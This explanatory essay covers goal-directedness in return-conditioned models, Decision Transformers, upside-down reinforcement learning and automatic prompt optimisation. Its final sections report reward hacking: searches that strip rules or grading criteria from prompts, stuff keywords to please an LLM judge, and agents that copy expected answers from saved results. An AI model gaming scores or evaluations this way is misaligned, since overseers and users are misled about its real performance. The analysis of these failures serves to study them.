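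In Russo's example of how little this can achieve, a player chooses between two slot machines, called arms. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The recorded player pulls each half the time, for a success rate of 0.5. Of the successes, 49.5% came from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2, so these become the new probabilities of pulling each arm. The success rate rises to 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so the step achieves 1% of the possible improvement.

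Russo proved that the size of the step follows an exact rule. For a single choice,

(V₊ − V) / V = Σ (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀ = (standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²,

where V₊ is the new success rate and the sum runs over the actions. On the left is the relative improvement. In the middle is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Russo calls the quantity on the right the action-influence, because it measures how much the player's random choice among actions affects the chance of success. In the example all three are 0.0001. In longer episodes the rule holds at each state for the gain from changing the choice there and then carrying on as before, and the full improvement is at least that large.

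The improvement is larger in the charity example. Suppose the charity had mailed its three letters in equal numbers, with donation rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, and then mailed them in proportion to the gifts each had brought in. The letters would make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the new mailing, and the overall donation rate would rise from 3.33% to 3.8%, a relative improvement of 14%. The action-influence is 0.14. The manager who sends only the best letter gets a donation rate of 5%.

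Russo showed that success conditioning also solves a trust-region problem, which means that it finds the largest improvement available without moving more than a set distance from the current policy. Russo's proof estimates this improvement as if the system kept visiting the same states as before. The distance is measured by the chi-squared divergence, weighted towards the states that successful episodes pass through, and the limit is the action-influence. In other trust-region methods a person sets the limit, but here the data determine it. Chi-squared divergence also heavily penalises moves towards actions that the recorded player rarely took. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate, and when it achieves little, the policy has visibly changed very little. The theorem does not cover the errors of a real network trained on limited data, apart from one bound that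 Russo gives separately.

In Key-to-Door, by contrast, a single round raised the success rate from about 3% to 95%. Conditioning on an event of probability V can multiply the probability of any episode by at most 1/V, much as picking the best of n random draws multiplies it by at most n. With V = 0.031 the limit is a factor of 32, and the measured success rate was about 31 times the random one. The gain came this close to the limit because the player's own moves decided nearly everything in that game. When chance plays no part, exact imitation of the successful episodes always succeeds. In the choice between slot machines, success depends almost entirely on chance, so the successful episodes look just like the failures.

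### What repetition adds

The step can be repeated. The new policy plays new episodes, a person or program keeps the successes, and the model trains on them. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives a formula for the policy after k rounds. For a single choice, the probability of an action is proportional to π₀(a) · Q(a)ᵏ. Q(a)ᵏ is the chance that action a succeeds k times in a row, so k rounds of conditioning on one success have the same effect as conditioning once on k successes. For Russo's two arms, the odds in favour of arm 2 after 100 rounds are (0.505/0.495)¹⁰⁰, or about 7.4 to 1.

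| Rounds | Choices of the better arm | Success rate | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50000 | 0% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.50005 | 1% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 0.50050 | 10% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 0.50381 | 76% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.50498 | 99.5% |

Most of the optimization therefore comes from the repetition. Russo had left open whether repeated rounds always reach the best policy. Brun and Sun proved that, for a broad class of problems, the rounds converge on the best policy that uses only actions the first player sometimes took. An action that starts with probability zero stays there, however good it is.

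Russo also showed that if the system gathers new episodes after every small adjustment of the weights, the procedure is the same as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except that the adjustments may differ in size. Few people would say that reinforcement learning leaves a system as neutral about outcomes as a weather forecast. In the example with two arms, after 100 rounds the model picks arm 2 in 88% of cases without anyone typing a target. The preference for success came from the rule for which episodes to keep, and repeating the procedure made it part of the weights.

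A selector who can measure results directly doesn't need 100 rounds. She could pull each arm many times, compare the success rates and use only the better one. But the arms are so similar that she would need about 20,000 pulls of each before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

### When a high target selects for luck

Success conditioning is safe because it conditions on what the person wants more of. Conditioning on a high target return may not be safe, since an episode can reach a high score through good choices or through luck. Suppose a system chooses once between two actions. The safe action always scores 5. The gamble scores 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, for an average of 2. The recorded player took each action half the time.

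Every return of 10 in the records came from the gamble, so a person who types 10 as the target gets the gamble, which earns 2 on average. That is less than the 3.5 she would average with a model that imitates the records without a target. Every return of 5 came from the safe action, so typing 5 gets her the safe action and a return of 5.

The model's prediction is correct, because players who ended up with 10 really had gambled. The problem is the criterion used to choose the target. A selector who takes the highest number in the records has J(c) = c, and types 10. If she instead runs some trial episodes with each target and sets J(c) to the average result, she types 5 and gets, on average, two and a half times the return from the same model. This requires enough trials. If she tries each target only once, there is a one in five chance that the gamble succeeds and she picks the wrong target.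 With ten trials of each, the chance that the gamble has the higher average is about 0.6%.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) showed that Decision Transformers and similar methods fail in this way when chance affects the results. It proposes sorting the recorded episodes into groups and conditioning on each group's average return. In the example, all the gambles would be labeled 2 and all the safe choices 5, so the highest number would be the right one to ask for. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that two very different behaviors can have the same average return, and a model conditioned on that average will mix them. It instead conditions on a learned summary of the future that is meant to leave out whatever the system cannot control.

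Russo warns about a related practice, return thresholding, in which developers count an episode as a success if its return exceeds some threshold. To see the effect of thresholding, we can compare it with a definition of success that preserves the average return. Russo's definition scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An episode that earned 5 out of a possible 10 therefore has a 50% chance of being labeled a success. Under this definition, the safe action succeeds half the time and the gamble 20% of the time.

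| What counts as success | Safe choices after one round | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Anything (plain imitation) | 50% | 3.50 |
| A random label, with probability return/10 | 71% | 4.14 |
| A return above 4 | 83% | 4.50 |
| A return above 6 | 0% | 2.00 |

A threshold of 4 does better than the faithful labels, because it separates the two actions more sharply. With a threshold of 6, only gambles count. Russo gives a formula for the trade-off:

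gain with the threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation.

I is the action-influence under the faithful labels, and Ĩ is the same quantity when success means beating the threshold. The correlation measures whether the actions that beat the threshold most often also have the best averages. For a threshold of 4, the two factors are 1.56 and 1, so the gain rises from 0.64 to 1.00. For a threshold of 6, they are 2.33 and −1, and the gain becomes a loss of 1.50.

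With only two actions, the correlation must be 1, −1 or undefined. In Russo's larger example, which has 100 arms, it changes gradually. One arm gives a reward close to 0.9 nearly every time. The other 99 average 0.5, with rewards clustered near 0 and 1. As the threshold rises from moderate to fairly high, the improvement becomes larger than the one from faithful labels, because the good arm beats the threshold reliably and the others mostly do not. If the threshold rises further, the volatile arms are the ones that beat it, and performance drops below its starting level. A developer who kept raising the threshold because it had helped so far could detect this drop only by checking the average return.

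### Whose preference the system expresses

The system repeatedly gambles for an average of 2 when it could have had 5 because the person asks for the highest number, treating it as a stand-in for the best result. Neither she nor the model likes risk, though an observer might conclude that the system does. She wants money, and the model only predicts what players did before receiving 10. She would see the same behaviour if she typed 0, because the gamble is also the only action that ever paid nothing.

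The person therefore decides which return to aim for, and it need not be high. Tanaka and colleagues suggest using the target to match computer game opponents to the player's skill, with a weak opponent for a beginner and a strong one for an expert. The same weights can produce both. Whoever defined the rewards also influences the behaviour. On HalfCheetah, for example, the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a higher target means a faster run. If the designers had rewarded standing still, a higher target would have meant less movement. Chen and colleagues warned that someone could cause unintended behaviour by designing the rewards maliciously.

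Some newer models do have a preference in their weights. Yang and Zhang compared several that train on a mixture of imitation and estimated value. One of them, QT, minimises its imitation error minus a multiple of its own action's estimated return. Across nine sets of robot records, it averaged about 90 on a scale where an expert scores 100, against 76 for the Decision Transformer. But it was worse at matching the return the person asked for, with an average error of 34.2 against 21.4, because it tends to choose high-return actions whatever number she types. Training with value estimates need not have this effect. Yang and Zhang's own model uses them only to make sure that a higher request leads to an action of higher estimated value. It scored about 95 with an average error of 9.0, so the person still chooses the return.

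With the plain Decision Transformer, the person also has to do the adapting. Suppose the gamble improves after training and now pays 10 with probability 0.8, for an average of 8. The model's weights still reflect the old records, so with a target of 5 it keeps choosing the safe action. By the causal test, the model with its fixed target is therefore not an agent. The selector who measures average results will notice the change the next time she runs her trials and switch to 10. The selector who always chooses the highest target was already typing 10, so she now earns an average of 8 even though she hasn't noticed the change.

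## The system sets its own target return

A program can set the target return from past results or from the model's own forecasts, without a person choosing it. Upside-down reinforcement learning does this during training, with a rule that raises the target as results improve. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer does it during play, by shifting the model's forecast of its own score upwards. The networks in both designs only learn to predict, and the systems aim for high scores mainly because of a few lines of code around the networks.

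### A loop that raises its own commands

In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained networks to follow commands such as "get a return of 50 in the next 100 steps". The network, which they call a behaviour function, takes in the current state, a desired return and a number of steps, and gives a probability for each action. If there were only a few possible states, one could find each probability by taking all recorded stretches of play with that starting state, length and return, and counting what share began with that action.

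In their toy example, one move gives a reward of 2 but leads to a further step with a reward of −1, while another move gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The first move is correct for the commands "a return of 2 in one step" and "a return of 1 in two steps", and the second is correct for "a return of 1 in one step". Like the Decision Transformer, the behaviour function is trained only to match recorded actions (supervised learning), whether the return was high or low.

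The full procedure is a loop:

1. The system plays some episodes with random actions, and a program stores them.
2. The program trains the network on the stored episodes.
3. It takes the stored episodes with the highest returns and calculates their mean return M, the standard deviation S and the average length.
4. It draws new commands for that average length, with desired returns spread evenly between M and M + S.
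5. The system plays new episodes with these commands, lowering the desired return after each reward.
6. The program adds the new episodes to the store, keeps only the best ones and goes back to step 2.

The pressure toward higher scores comes from setting high commands and keeping the best episodes. Suppose the store has room for five episodes, with returns of 160, 180, 200, 220 and 240. Their mean is 200 and their standard deviation is 28, so the next commands lie between 200 and 228. If the next five episodes return 190, 210, 220, 230 and 250, the program keeps the best five of the ten. The mean rises to 232, and the next commands lie between 232 and 244.

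Suppose the program instead kept the worst five of those ten episodes and drew commands between M − S and M. The next commands would lie between 171 and 188, and the system's returns would gradually fall. The network and its training loss would be the same.

Without either rule, the system would have no reason to move in any direction. If the program kept every episode and drew its commands at random from the returns recorded so far, then for a single choice the probability of action a would be

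Σ P(R) · P(a | R) = P(a),

where the sum runs over the returns R. The system would take each action as often as it had before. Either rule alone can raise scores. Keeping the best episodes makes the network imitate better and better play, much as in repeated rounds of success conditioning, and high commands pick out the better play from a mixed store.

The two rules put the preference in different parts of the system. The choice of episodes affects the weights, because the network learns from the episodes that remain in the store, but a command is only an input. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by giving a trained system a range of commands in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The returns it achieved had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns they requested. The network could still produce low returns on command, although most of its later training episodes had scored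 close to the maximum. Some of their other networks did not produce very low returns on command, probably because the store no longer held any such episodes to learn from.

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), the companion report that set out the general idea, Schmidhuber suggested bolder rules, such as commanding twice the highest return so far. No recorded episode has reached such a return, so the network has to extrapolate. He also noted that deleting the less rewarding trials would bias the system towards rewarding behaviour, but that it could then lose the ability to follow commands for low returns. Srivastava and colleagues found that the rule for setting commands matters a great deal in practice, since learning slows down or stops if the new episodes are too similar to the old ones.

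### How well the loop works

The main experiments covered four tasks, with 20 training runs on each. In LunarLander, the system did about as well as DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but not as well as A2C, another algorithm. In TakeCover, a game based on Doom, it clearly beat both. On a simulated swimming robot, it beat two of three standard algorithms and matched the third. It was much slower than the others to learn to balance a double pendulum, and some runs failed to solve the task in the time allowed.

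Srivastava and colleagues then withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode. Most of the standard algorithms became unstable or very slow, or failed completely. The upside-down system kept much of its performance, and on the pendulum it improved. It learns from the total return over a stretch of play, so the timing of the rewards matters less.

They had to design the network so that the command would reliably influence its output. Simply adding the command to the state description gave very inconsistent results. Designs in which the command changes the strength of other connections were considerably more reliable. On some tasks, the Decision Transformer's return tokens similarly had little influence on its actions.

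### When the loop settles on a worse policy

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) that a loop of this kind can fail to find the best policy if chance affects the results. It can even start from the best policy and get worse.

Their example has two actions, left and right, and two destinations with the same names. Each action leads to the destination of the same name with probability 0.6 and otherwise to the other one. A program commands the system to reach one of the destinations, chosen with equal probability. The best policy is to take the action that matches the command, which succeeds 60% of the time.

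Suppose the system starts with this policy. Training treats every episode as a good example of how to reach the place where it ended. If the system took the left action but arrived on the right, that episode becomes an example of how to reach the right. Of the episodes that end on the right, 40% began with the left action, so the network learns to take the left action 40% of the time when the command is "right". It now reaches the commanded side 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and further rounds of training don't change that.

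The outcome is different if the program throws away the episodes that missed their command, because each round then multiplies the odds of the correct action by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The table shows how often the system reaches the commanded destination if it starts by choosing at random.

| Rounds of training | Program keeps every episode | Program keeps only episodes that met their command |
|---|---|---|
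| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 59.7% |

Both columns use the same training loss and differ only in the choice of episodes. In a follow-up, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) point out that this selection turns the loop into reward-weighted regression, an older method that provably reaches the best policy. Keeping the best episodes has the same effect if the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and the network trains on stretches that run to the end of an episode. The store gradually fills with episodes whose target and actual return were both 1.

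They also describe a case in which favouring high returns can lower the average, much like the Decision Transformer's gamble on 10.

The 2022 proof covers only part of the system. To keep the analysis simple, Štrupl and colleagues left out the two rules that push the loop's scores up. They gave no preference to high-return episodes, and they drew commands from a fixed distribution instead of raising them. The proof does show that supervised learning on relabelled episodes does not reliably improve the policy by itself. Schmidhuber had reserved the simple version of the loop for environments without chance, where it does reach the best policy. The 2025 paper extends this to near-optimal behaviour in environments with very little randomness, though its results for endless repetition of the loop need extra conditions. This may partly explain why the method worked on simulated robots.

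### Tilting the model's own forecast

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single network on records of DQN systems playing 41 Atari games at every stage of learning. Setting a target return by hand would have been awkward, because a return that is modest in one game may be impossible in another.

The researchers therefore moved the return token from before the picture of the game to after it, so the network learns to forecast the return from what is on the screen and then to predict the action from the return. During play, ordinary code repeats four steps:

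1. The network gives a probability for each possible return from −20 to 100.
2. The code multiplies each probability by exp(κr), where r is the return rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. The code draws a target return from this new distribution.
4. The network predicts an action given the target, and the code carries it out.

The multiplication in step 2 is an exponential tilt. Lee and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule by assuming that the probability of expert play grows as exp(κr), and they set κ to 10.

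Suppose the network forecasts rescaled returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With κ = 10, the weights are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × e⁵ ≈ 37.1 and 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.1%, 3.3% and 96.7%, so the system will almost always request a return of 1, even though the network forecast it with a probability of only 0.05.

| κ | Target of 0 | Target of 0.5 | Target of 1 | Average target |
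|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.175 |
| 1 | 56.1% | 33.0% | 10.9% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0.98 |

All four rows use the same weights, and the sign of κ alone determines whether the system aims for high or low returns. At κ = 0 the code draws targets from the forecast, which amounts to imitating the recorded players, by the sum given earlier for upside-down reinforcement learning. At κ = −10 it nearly always requests the worst return. Lee and colleagues did not test negative values, and a network that responded poorly to low targets might still play fairly well.

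The tilt closely resembles the exp(βU) term in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, but it starts from the network's forecast instead of equal probabilities. κ therefore determines how strongly the system favours high returns over likely ones.

Although κ supplies the preference, the network's forecast of what is achievable still limits what the code can request. Suppose the network gave a return of 1 a probability of only 0.0001 and moved the rest of that probability to a return of 0. With κ = 10, the code would then request 1 only 5.5% of the time and 0.5 about 93% of the time.

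Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 returns from the forecast and taking the highest. With some changes to the other sampling settings, this worked about as well. The code repeats this small outer search before every action, with "higher is better" as the criterion. In the example, the chance that at least one of 128 draws is a 1 is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%.

### What the tilt adds

The system scored 126% on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%. The recorded players scored 101%. Both figures are averages over the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of a few extreme games. Systems that specialised in a single game still did better.

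Lee and colleagues trained the large network once, because it took eight days on 64 specialised chips. They trained a smaller version five times, and its scores averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 25-point gap between the large network and its records is much larger than that spread, although the large network's own spread is unknown.

For comparison, they trained a network of the same kind to imitate the records without forecasting or using returns. The Decision Transformer did better in 31 of the 41 games. With the smaller networks, they also trained the imitator on only the best 10% of episodes. This helped, but the Decision Transformer, which could learn from bad play without repeating it, still did better when trained on all the episodes.

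These comparisons involve networks with different weights. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) changed the tilt but kept the weights fixed. The system played text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open door". For each game the researchers had one complete human walkthrough, and they created about a thousand worse episodes. Most of these followed a walkthrough part of the way and then took 100 random steps.

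They tested tilts of 0, 1, 10 and 20 on five difficult games, and the scores rose with the tilt. At 20, the system did as well as when the researchers set the target by hand to the known maximum score. It did worse than a network that had imitated only the human walkthroughs when the tilt was 0, but better at 10 and 20. Their code takes the return with the highest tilted probability instead of drawing one at random, so in the example above, the system would always request a return of 0 at a tilt of 0.

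The choice of what to forecast also made a large difference. Gontier and colleagues trained a separate network for each quantity and used a tilt of 10 with all of them. The system averaged 26.7% of the best human score when the network forecast the remaining return, 36.4% when it forecast only the next reward, and 36.6% when it forecast the final score. In one game, *Enchanter*, switching from the remaining return to the next reward raised the score from 45 to 235.

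The Atari system has a less obvious setting of this kind. Its records store every reward as −1, 0 or +1, so hitting a target worth 1,000 points adds no more to the return than hitting one worth 10. The tilt therefore favours scoring often, even though the final evaluation is based on points.

### Estimating the preference from records

The tilt is the same for all games, but its effect varies between them. The range from −20 to 100 covers 120 points, so with κ = 10 each extra point of return raises the weight by only 8.7%. If a game's possible returns were 0, 5 and 10, again with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the code would select the highest return less than a tenth of the time.

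In other games the tilt sets the target too high. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that it could set targets between 60 and 100 in games whose records contained no returns in that range. The tilt gives a return 148 times the weight of one 60 points lower, so even a small error in the forecast can determine the target.

Their Target Return Optimizer replaces the exponential with a count for each game. They label the last 10% of a recorded player's episodes as expert play. The weight for a return is the fraction of episodes with that return that are labeled expert.

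For example, suppose there are 1,000 recorded episodes, of which 700 returned 0, 250 returned 0.5 and 50 returned 1. Of the last 100, 10 returned 0, 80 returned 0.5 and 10 returned 1. The last 100 make up 10/700, 80/250 and 10/50 of the episodes with each return, or 1.4%, 32% and 20%. Multiplying these shares by the forecast probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rescaling gives targets of 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, the same proportions as in the last 100 episodes. If the forecast matches the records, the system therefore aims for whatever the recorded player was getting near the end of its training, which need not be the highest return. In the game *Amidar*, the estimated weights look more like a bell curve than an exponential.

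The optimizer also corrects the network's forecast. It compares the forecasts in the first 20 steps of play with the recorded returns, and the more they differ, the more it relies on the records.

Tatematsu and Wachi applied both changes to Lee and colleagues' published network without retraining it. On 39 of the games, the average score rose from 1.35 to 1.73 times the human score, an improvement of 28% that came entirely from choosing different targets. The average was 1.61 with the counted weights alone and 1.37 with the corrected forecast alone. The score rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in 4. In *Krull* it rose from 1.0 to 6.3 times the human level, but in *Frostbite* it fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

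### Requesting a quantile

*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design that LinkedIn uses to decide which notifications to send. For each candidate notification, the system can send a push message, show a badge on the app or do nothing. The usual method of subtracting each reward from the target does not work here, because a user may click on one notification after the system has decided about the next.

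The network instead forecasts quantiles of the return. The 0.7 quantile is the value that the return has a 70% chance of falling below. Staff choose the quantile, and the network computes the corresponding target return for each user at each moment. A user who rarely clicks therefore gets a lower target for clicks than one who clicks often. Visits to the site and a penalty for sending too many notifications have their own targets.

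Targeting a moderate quantile can also avoid some gambles. In the earlier choice between a safe 5 and a gamble on 10, the recorded player got 0 in 40% of episodes, 5 in 50% and 10 in 10%. The 0.7 quantile is 5, so the system takes the safe action, whereas with a tilt of κ = 10 it would request 10 about 97% of the time. But the 0.95 quantile is 10, so a system targeting that quantile would gamble too.

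LinkedIn tested the system on 2% of its users for a week, against an earlier system based on reinforcement learning. User sessions rose by 0.72% and notifications fell by 1.68%, while the share of notifications that users clicked did not change significantly. A basic version, which gave everyone in a group of users the same target rather than one set by the network, had already raised sessions by 0.51%. Adding the network's forecast targets had no significant effect on sessions, but it reduced notifications by 1.18% and raised the click rate by 0.43%.

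Staff looked for the best quantiles near 0.7. In a series of live tests, the click rate rose as they raised the quantile for clicks. They were running their own outer search, in which the quantile was the input and the behaviour of real users was the measure of success.

### Does the model choose its goal?

The claim that these models choose their own goals is partly true. Nobody at Google decided what return the Atari system should aim for at a particular moment in *Breakout*, and the number depended on a forecast the network had learned. But the forecast isn't biased towards high returns, so it would be more accurate to say that the system sets its own targets, while people decide whether those targets should be high or low.

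A better test of whether a system chooses its own goal is whether it can change the rule, rather than who wrote it. People write the rules for every artificial system, so if authorship were the test, no machine could ever choose a goal. For example, a program could try κ = 5 and κ = 10, compare the results and keep the better setting. The system would then have chosen κ, although someone would still have had to define "better". None of the designs here includes such a program for its main rule, and at LinkedIn people do this tuning.

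The Target Return Optimizer is a harder case, because its rule comes from data. Tatematsu and Wachi say it works without human knowledge of each game, but they chose to count the last 10% of episodes as expert play, a choice they acknowledge is open to discussion. If a recorded player had got worse towards the end of its training, the optimizer would have set its target to match the worse results.

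The two main designs also differ in whether they can find a new way to reach a target. Suppose somebody reversed a game's controls, so that "left" moved the player right. An upside-down system that was still training would record new episodes, keep the ones that scored well and eventually learn the new controls. It would pass the causal test of agency. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer has frozen weights and takes only the last four frames of the game as input. It would probably keep setting high target returns and choosing the actions that used to earn them. Its targets might drop as the game went badly, but its code has no step for trying the opposite direction and learning from the result.

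## An algorithm searches for the best prompt

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program tries many instructions on a frozen language model and keeps those that score best on some task. Because a prompt can be any text, while a Decision Transformer's target return is a single number, the program has far more inputs to choose from and far more ways to raise the score without improving performance on the task. The search usually uses a language model to write the instructions as well as to carry them out.

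### The basic loop

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced a method called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). Their main test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. OPRO repeats four steps:

1. A program shows a language model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, and three sample problems.
2. The model writes eight new instructions, with the aim of scoring higher.
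3. The program tries each one on a frozen model with about 260 problems and records the percentage of correct answers.
4. It adds the new instructions and their scores to the list and goes back to step 1.

The frozen model, Google's PaLM 2-L, solved 34.0% of the test problems without an instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", a phrase human researchers had found. OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", raised this to 80.2%. OPRO's instructions also beat the human phrase by more than 5 points on 19 of 23 harder reasoning tasks.

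In one run, PaLM 2-L filled both roles. It had been trained only to continue text, not to be helpful or to seek high scores. The search still found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. The instructions are listed from worst to best, which probably makes an even better one a likely continuation, much as a high target return makes skilled moves more likely in a Decision Transformer.

### How much comes from the scores

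The model might write good instructions without feedback, so testing whether the search helps requires a comparison without scores. Yang and colleagues had a model write 50 instructions at once, without feedback. None of them beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which gave 60.8% accuracy on the test problems. With feedback after every eight instructions, the search reached 76.3% after about 40 instructions. Hiding the scores while keeping the list in order also produced worse instructions than showing them.

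Feedback helps only if the proposing model can use it. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the maths experiment with smaller models, using the same model to propose prompts and to solve the problems.

| Model | Correct with "Let's think step by step" | Correct with OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2 7B | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaMa-2 13B | 32.8% | 31.2% |
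| LLaMa-2 70B | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

The selection rule was the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. A search that keeps its best instruction can do worse than a familiar phrase only if the model never proposes that phrase or the sample of problems gives a misleading score. For LLaMa-2 70B, the search chose "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The accuracy of LLaMa-2 13B also depended on the wording of the request to the proposing model, ranging from 10.4% to 31.2% across four versions.

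Newer models are much better at this, though not at every kind of optimisation. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) gave language models numerical problems such as dividing power among radio channels. The answers became less reliable as the number of variables grew, but repeated feedback extended the range of problems the models could handle.

### Learning from the failures

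OPRO gives the proposing model a score but doesn't explain what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use much more of the available information. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and repeats this procedure:

1. A program picks a prompt that holds the top score on at least one validation problem, favouring prompts that lead on many.
2. It runs the frozen model with that prompt on a few training problems, and saves the model's reasoning and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
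3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores higher on the same problems, the program adds it to the pool and scores it on the validation problems.

The program finally returns the prompt with the best average score. Keeping specialists in the pool helps because a search that always rewrites the current best prompt tends to get stuck. On four tasks, always rewriting the best prompt raised the average score by 6.0 points, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

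Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with three other prompt optimisers (Trace, MIPROv2 and TextGrad) and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples, and TextGrad has a model criticise the results and revise the prompt accordingly. The table gives averages over six tasks, on problems the search had not used.

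| Method | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Trace | 56.3 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| TextGrad | 59.1 | not tested |
| GRPO | not tested | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better on competition maths, with 38% against 32%.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) replaces scores with comparisons. A language model compares the outputs of two prompts, without seeing the prompts, and picks the better set. Another model then rewrites the losing prompt. On nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o, PrefPO averaged 87.5%, MIPROv2 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%, compared with 71.3% without examples or optimisation. The gaps between the top methods were mostly no larger than the variation between runs, so GEPA's lead in its own tests may not carry over to other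 tasks.

### Does the search pursue its score?

If a search pursues its score, changing what earns a high score should change the prompt it finds. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by reversing GEPA's reward, so that it searched for instructions that made a model fail at competition maths. Each instruction still had to describe the task correctly and include everything the model needed. GEPA searched on problems from 2022 to 2024, and its final instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 problems from 76% to 10%. The researchers also steered the proposing model towards adding trivia, so the reversed reward was not the only change. Still, the same search method now found a prompt that made the model worse at the task, much as the charity's researcher found the weakest letter with the same model the manager used.

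In commercial use, a prompt search can accidentally improve the score while making the prompt worse at its task. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running prompt searches for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In one case, a data error had marked some illegal contracts as acceptable. When the model correctly pointed out missing tax clauses, the scoring program counted this as a mistake, so the search deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

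Another search was meant to improve a judge, a language model that rates code from 1 to 5. The proposing model replaced the list of grading criteria in the judge's prompt with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's own 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program chose the prompt with the placeholder as the best.

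A search for better explanations of contract defects found that the judge favoured certain keywords. The search added them to a standard opening for every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the model was no better at finding defects.

By the causal test, the goal of these searches was a higher score. They behaved like the program that kept choosing letters to get website visits after the charity's payment page had broken. The frozen model doesn't need a preference for high scores, because the code that keeps the higher-scoring prompt supplies one. The model that proposes prompts makes the search more competent, and it is usually also asked to raise the score.

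One of Wahi's cases was different because the shortcut came from the model being tested. Agents with file access opened saved results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. The agents revealed the copying by passing a faulty case whose expected answer was too absurd to come from honest analysis.

### The arithmetic of a faulty score

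Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute such failures to compression. A score reduces many requirements to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same mark. The amount of damage depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose a prompt's score is s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the error. Let both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of each other. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. If a program draws n prompts at random, the highest score is √2 · mₙ on average, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. This is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of the winning score on average:

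expected quality = expected error = mₙ / √2.

The best of 10 prompts therefore has an expected quality and error of about 1.1 each, and the best of 1,000 about 2.3 each. If the scores had no error, the expected qualities would be 1.5 and 3.2. As the program compares more prompts, it overrates the winner more, but the winner also gets better. With larger errors, the winner still improves, but more slowly. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the expected quality would be mₙ/√10, or 0.5 for the best of 10 and 1.0 for the best of 1,000.

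In real prompt searches, the winning prompt's score tends to overstate how well the prompt works. In OPRO's results, accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the problems used for the search than on new problems. Testing on new problems reveals this kind of luck, but not a judge's bias toward certain keywords if the same judge marks the new problems.

Quality can fall if a few prompts have very large errors. Suppose one prompt in 500 contains a shortcut that adds 10 to its score without improving its quality.

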